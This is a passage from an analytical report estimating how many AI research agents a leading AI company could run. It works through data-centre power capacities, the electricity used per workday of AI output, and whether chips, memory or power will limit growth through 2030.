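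A company can also save power by testing ideas on smaller models, which makes research labour a better substitute for computing. But the results may not carry over to larger models. One of the five gave the example of training on human ratings, which helps models such as GPT-3 but may not help GPT-2. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that better algorithms cut the computing needed to train small models by a factor of 1.5 a year, compared with 2.5 for the largest ones. This could mean that the best ideas only show up at large scale. However, companies were building ever larger models at the time and may have looked for ideas that suited those models. With a fixed supply of chips, they might find more ideas that work in small models.

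### Diminishing returns to more researchers

Extra copies of an AI researcher may be worth less even when there are enough chips for their experiments. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples by taking the low-hanging ones. Adding more robots of the same height soon helps little, because the remaining apples can only be reached by a taller robot.

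METR tested agents on the contest mentioned above, a race to train a small language model as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder, people had made the training 33 times faster in 82 steps. METR estimated that a further 1% speedup took a person about 16 hours, or around $2,500, and called the figure very uncertain. Six AI models worked separately from an already highly optimised version of the program, each with up to $10,000 to spend. At the human rate, that money would have bought a speedup of about 4% (our arithmetic). The agents made only small contributions. A shortage of chips was probably not the main obstacle, because the contest uses a small model and each test is cheap.

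Large numbers of researchers also have to divide the work and combine the results. Epoch AI argues that research is limited by whichever is scarcer, the researchers and chips or the means of coordinating them. In the past, companies usually ran short of researchers and chips first, because methods of coordination improved quickly enough to keep up. They may not if the number of AI researchers grows a hundredfold in a year. An agent that repeats a test because it never saw another agent's result uses as much electricity as the first agent did and adds almost nothing. A company could therefore double its power use for both researchers and experiments and get much less than twice as much research.

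## How many researchers fit in one project's power supply

The largest AI data centres now have about a gigawatt of computing equipment each, and the companies that might run large populations of AI researchers rent several gigawatts spread over many sites. A million researchers could need anything from a small part of one such site's power to more power than any company has today, depending on how much electricity each researcher uses per workday.

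### What one project controls now

A data centre that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, became the largest operating AI site in October 2026, when it grew from 910 to 1,037 MW, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026). It overtook Colossus 2 in Memphis, which has about 946 MW and belongs to SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's company, formerly xAI). OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, is third at 824 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average.

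These figures count only the computing hardware. Adding cooling and losses at Epoch AI's default multipliers would bring New Carlisle to about 1.2 GW and Colossus 2 to about 1.3 GW (our arithmetic). Each estimate has about an 80% chance of being within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, so the order of the top three is uncertain. The order also depends on the unit. Kiplinger's *Mapping the Mega Data Centers Powering the AI Revolution*, which uses Epoch AI's data, ranks Colossus 2 first by computing power, with 1.1 million H100e against 818,000 at New Carlisle.

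But a single site is a poor measure of the power one project controls. Anthropic has agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 from SpaceXAI, and it also uses Amazon's and Google's chips elsewhere. The next table gives the power of two whole fleets.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1.4 GW (OpenAI's estimate) |
| End of 2026, forecast | 5 to 6 GW | 3 to 4 GW (OpenAI's estimate) or 5 to 6 GW |
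| End of 2027, forecast | about 12 GW | 7 to 8 GW (OpenAI's estimate) |
| 2030, planned | 30 GW | no figure |

OpenAI's estimates for Anthropic come from an April 2026 memo to investors, which Kim describes in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. The memo argued that OpenAI's computing gave it a lead over Anthropic, so its figures for Anthropic may be too low. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites the third-party forecasts of 5 to 6 GW. The 12 GW figure is Epoch AI's illustration of OpenAI's own forecast of "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027.

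Neither company has published its capacity for December 2026. Anthropic's October IPO filing gives no figure in gigawatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. We assume a leading company's fleet has 5 GW of capacity at the end of 2026, though anything from 3 to 6 GW would fit the evidence for Anthropic.

### What a population of researchers would draw

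We use three figures for the electricity needed to produce a human workday of output: 1.6 kWh, from Epoch AI's count of the workers OpenAI could run; 20 kWh, from the forum model of token bills; and 200 kWh, near the top of our estimate for Anthropic as a whole. The table gives the average load. We did the arithmetic for this table and the next two.

| Workers | At 1.6 kWh per workday | At 20 kWh | At 200 kWh |
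|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.7 MW | 8 MW | 83 MW |
| 100,000 | 7 MW | 83 MW | 830 MW |
| 1 million | 67 MW | 830 MW | 8.3 GW |
| 10 million | 670 MW | 8.3 GW | 83 GW |

Judging by Anthropic's filing, the 200 kWh column looks too high for the work its agents do now. When we converted bills to electricity, we assumed that running costs were 60% of the price of a token. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.38 billion on serving paying customers, which was 15% of its $16.29 billion revenue. At that share, a dollar of tokens corresponds to 0.1–0.17 kWh, and our estimate for Anthropic as a whole falls from 90–220 kWh per human workday of output to 19–30 kWh.

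The same correction cuts the forum model's workday from 20 kWh to 2 or 3 kWh, close to Epoch AI's 1.6. The 20 kWh column therefore rests more on Anthropic's average, which includes failures and duplicated work, than on the forum model. We give the 20 kWh column the most weight. We keep the 200 kWh column to allow for harder research that takes many more tokens or failed attempts than today's average.

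Running the researchers takes only part of a project's power. If they use 6% of it, as in Dean's forecast for the leading company of 2027, the whole project needs about 17 times as much power as the researchers alone.

| Workers | Whole project at 1.6 kWh per workday | At 20 kWh | At 200 kWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 11 MW | 140 MW | 1.4 GW |
| 100,000 | 110 MW | 1.4 GW | 14 GW |
| 1 million | 1.1 GW | 14 GW | 140 GW |
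| 10 million | 11 GW | 140 GW | 1,400 GW |

A project the size of New Carlisle could power a million workers at 1.6 kWh, along with everything else the project does. At 20 kWh they would need slightly more power than OpenAI expects to have at the end of 2027. At 200 kWh the project would need 140 GW, close to 30% of average American electricity use. The bottom right-hand cell of the table is about three times average American electricity use.

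Anthropic seems to devote much less than 6% of its power to agents now. If its fleet grew steadily from 1.4 GW towards the forecasts for the end of 2026, it had 2.3 to 3.7 GW in August. At $4 an hour each and the new rate, the 30,000 agents on its main internal platform would have drawn 13 to 20 MW, under 1% of that (our arithmetic). Our earlier figure of 4% to 13% was too high because we underestimated both the fleet and the profit in the price of a token. Agents on other platforms would raise the share, and some of the 30,000 may have cost more than $4 an hour.

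### How the forecasts compare

Turning the calculation round gives the number of workers that each supply could support if 6% of it ran researchers.

| Power supply | Power for researchers | Workers at 1.6 kWh | Workers at 20 kWh | Workers at 200 kWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle now, about 1.2 GW all-in | 75 MW | 1.1 million | 90,000 | 9,000 |
| Leading company, end of 2026, 5 GW | 300 MW | 4.5 million | 360,000 | 36,000 |
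| Leading company in AI 2027, end of 2027, 10 GW | 600 MW | 9 million | 720,000 | 72,000 |
| OpenAI's plan for 2030, 30 GW | 1.8 GW | 27 million | 2.2 million | 220,000 |

Dean projects that the leading AI company will need 10 GW in December 2027, or 0.8% of American generating capacity. He expects AI to need about 60 GW worldwide by then, with 50 GW of it in the United States, or around 3.5% of the country's capacity. OpenAI's own forecast for 2027 is at least as high as Dean's. Even in the least favourable column, 10 GW would power 72,000 AI workers, several times the number of people doing this research today.

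The table holds the electricity per workday constant, which makes the 2030 row pessimistic. If the same work took half as much electricity each year as the year before, the 2030 figure would rise from 2.2 million workers to about 35 million.

Epoch AI and EPRI, an American electricity research institute, expect the largest individual training runs to draw a similar amount of power in 2030, between 4 and 16 GW. They start from runs of a little over 100 MW in 2025 and estimate that power per run will grow by a factor of 2.2 to 2.9 a year. Computing per run grows faster, by a factor of 4 to 5 a year, but better energy efficiency and longer runs reduce the power needed. Between runs, a company with that much power could run about 5 to 19 million workers at 20 kWh a day each (our arithmetic).

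A training run needs its chips closely connected. The largest site that Epoch AI tracks, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, will have about 2.3 GW of computing hardware when it is complete in 2028, so a run of 4 to 16 GW would have to span several such sites. Google DeepMind has already trained models across several campuses, but this gets harder as runs grow. Running AI researchers is inference, which Epoch AI and EPRI note is naturally suited to scattered sites. A company could therefore put its researchers wherever it had a hundred megawatts to spare, and keep its largest sites for the experiments that need them.

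### Chips against power

Companies usually buy chips and power in the same contract. Dina (2026), in *TensorWave OpenAI deal*, reports an order for 457 MW of AMD chips over six years. SemiAnalysis estimates that OpenAI's $250 billion agreement with Microsoft amounts to about 7 GW. Outsiders therefore have trouble telling whether a company is short of chips or electricity, because either shortage leaves it short of computing.

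One way to separate them is to estimate how much power the world's new chips will need. Dean expects chipmakers to produce the equivalent of 11 million H100s in 2025, 25 million in 2026 and 60 million in 2027. Using his all-in power figure for each year's chips, we calculate that they will need about 8, 18 and 33 GW of new capacity. Power per H100-equivalent falls every year, but production grows so fast that the new capacity needed still roughly doubles annually.

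Dean thinks advanced packaging, which joins processors to their memory, and production of the high-bandwidth memory itself will limit chip output until the end of 2027. He expects makers to double their raw capacity for both each year, but lowers this to growth of 1.65 times a year because newer designs are harder to make. The factories that print the processors had plenty of spare capacity when he wrote, since AI chips used at most 3% of the two most advanced production lines at TSMC, the largest chipmaker, in 2023.

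SK Hynix, the largest maker of high-bandwidth memory, expects a shortage of it through 2030. The company gains from that expectation, but installation times also suggest that chips were scarcer than power until at least late 2025. If power were short, chips would pile up after delivery. Epoch AI estimates that makers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, of which roughly 16 million were running if installation takes a quarter, or 12 million if it takes two. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that its hardware took about three months to install, and by late that year it said installation took weeks. CoreWeave is only one company, though, and it may have secured its electricity early.

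DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology publisher, disagrees and calls power the binding constraint. According to Futurism's *Bragging Rights*, which relies on Bloomberg and the writer Ed Zitron, companies have postponed or cancelled roughly half of the data centres due to open in the United States, partly because electrical components are scarce. Lawsuits and local opposition have held up a site in Utah that could eventually use 9 GW, more than the whole state uses now.

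Figures like "half" probably exaggerate the effect on the leading companies, because many announced projects never had firm backing. Epoch AI lists a planned site only once construction has started and the project has a good chance of completion, and Kiplinger reports that the large sites on its list are on pace. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* (2026) counts 76 of these sites in operation and 20 under construction, and separately lists eight projects that opponents have contested, blocked or stopped. Epoch AI's list is biased in the opposite direction because it leaves out projects that never get a power connection.

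The price of electricity is unlikely to limit a project's power supply. According to Epoch AI (2026), SpaceXAI's plans for Colossus 2 come to $58 billion for 1,531 MW of computing hardware, or $38 billion per gigawatt. Spread over four years, that is $9.5 billion a year. Running a gigawatt all year at 6 cents per kWh costs about $0.5 billion, so tripling the price of electricity would raise the total annual cost by about a tenth. If the power connection came a month after the chips were delivered, the delay would waste about $0.8 billion per gigawatt (our arithmetic).

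That explains why developers are willing to pay for their own power stations. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) found that the largest proposals are campuses of several gigawatts that would generate their own electricity off the grid, while others would combine a grid connection with smaller generators on site. Developers can't easily pay to avoid delays, because there are queues for turbines, transformers and permits.

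We think chips and memory will limit the leading companies through 2027, and that power is more likely to do so by 2030. Dean expects chip production to grow only 1.25 times a year after 2027, once AI chips have used up the spare capacity in TSMC's factories. By our arithmetic, if chips improve at his assumed rates, the power needed for each year's new chips would still rise by about a third a year, and the world's AI chips would need around 245 GW by the end of 2030 if none were retired. Epoch AI and EPRI consider more than 100 GW plausible by then. The gap between these figures is evidence that power will become the limit, but it is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because Epoch AI and EPRI give their figure as a floor and did not model the limits on supply.

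Funding could also slow growth in the number of chips before power does. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's running AI chips at the end of 2025. If their computing capacity quadruples each year while the world's triples, they will use about 80% of it within five years. After that they could grow only as fast as the industry, so continued quadrupling would require worldwide spending on AI equipment, already approaching $1 trillion a year, to more than double annually.

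### Converting existing chips

A company needs no new power connection if it moves chips it already has from other work to AI researchers. Anthropic describes its computing as a single resource that all its workloads share, and it has software that spreads work across chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. It could probably move chips between uses within days. In August, OpenAI shifted most of the chips it had taken from Astra's experiments to other models within a week.

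At least 66% of Anthropic's spending on computing in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use. The same share of a 5 GW company's power would be 3.3 GW. Switching a tenth of that to AI researchers would support another 400,000 of them at 20 kWh a day each, or 5 million at 1.6 kWh (our arithmetic).

A company that runs AI researchers on its existing chips has to take those chips from other work. Taking them from customers is expensive, because Anthropic earned nearly $7 in revenue for each dollar of computing it spent on serving customers. Taking them from experiments means the new researchers can test fewer ideas, so the company would probably run into falling returns before it ran short of electricity.

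Such a company could also replace its older chips without enlarging its power connection. We calculated the power per H100e for several sites from Epoch AI's data, and took the computing power of Colossus 2 and of the planned site in New Mexico from Kiplinger. The figures cover only computing hardware, not cooling.

| Site | Computing hardware | H100e | kW per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horinger, China (mostly Huawei chips) | 170 MW | 81,000 | 2.1 |
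| New Carlisle (Amazon chips) | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 1.3 |
| Colossus 2 (Nvidia chips) | 946 MW | 1.1 million | 0.86 |
| Abilene (Nvidia chips) | 824 MW | 1.0 million | 0.81 |
| Lake Mariner (Google chips) | 210 MW | 293,000 | 0.72 |
| Stargate New Mexico, planned for 2028 | 1,750 MW | 5.1 million | 0.34 |

If New Carlisle had chips as efficient as those planned for New Mexico, its present power supply would run about 3 million H100e, 3.7 times as many as now (our arithmetic). A company with a fixed amount of power would then be limited by how many new chips it could get. The number of researchers might grow by a larger or smaller factor, depending on the new chips' memory speed.

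The number of researchers also depends on which chips a project can buy. In the table, Huawei's site in Horinger uses 2.6 times as much power per H100e as Abilene. If the same ratio holds for running models, a Chinese project restricted to such chips would need 2.6 times as much electricity for the same population, and would be more likely to run short of it.

### Adding new sites

A company that has to build capacity has less control over the timing. Anthropic links its revenue growth in 2026 to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months ahead, and its new contracts deliver chips in stages from 2026 to 2031. When demand exceeds this capacity, it rents computing at short notice for a higher price per unit. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast*, citing The Wall Street Journal, Amazon, Google and Microsoft have been unwilling to supply all the capacity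 Anthropic wants because they increasingly see it as a competitor.

Anthropic is starting to arrange some of its chips and power separately. Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, partners provide the land and electricity and run the data centres, while Anthropic leases the computing capacity, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*. Anthropic's filing lists delays in power connections and shortages of chips as separate risks. OpenAI has leased a 10 GW campus, as Deutscher (2026) reports in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*, but a lease does not show when the power will arrive. The largest sites under construction will take until 2027 or 2028 to reach 1.5 to 2.3 GW each.

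IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* reports that in June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates electricity transmission between American states, ordered all six regional grid operators under its authority to justify or reform how they connect data centres and other large users. Anthropic has promised to bring new generation online and to use less power when demand peaks. The second promise would be easier to keep with AI researchers than with a chat service, because a company can pause them for an hour without keeping a customer waiting. Pausing them leaves expensive chips idle, but losing a few dozen hours a year is worthwhile if it brings the grid connection a year sooner.

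The population's growth depends on the growth in power multiplied by the fall in electricity per workday. At the end of 2026, a 5 GW company could run 360,000 workers if each used 20 kWh per workday and together they used 6% of its power. If its power grows 2.5 times in 2027, as OpenAI's forecast implies, and only the chips improve, at 1.4 times a year, it could run about 1.3 million workers at the end of 2027. With the fivefold yearly improvement we considered earlier, which includes better models and software as well as chips, it could run 4.5 million.

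A company that could add neither power nor chips would get only the part of that improvement due to models and software, about 3.6 times a year. It would also reach about 1.3 million workers (our arithmetic). A year of rapid software progress would therefore increase its workforce as much as two and a half times the power and a new generation of chips would, provided that each workday of research did not need more tokens.
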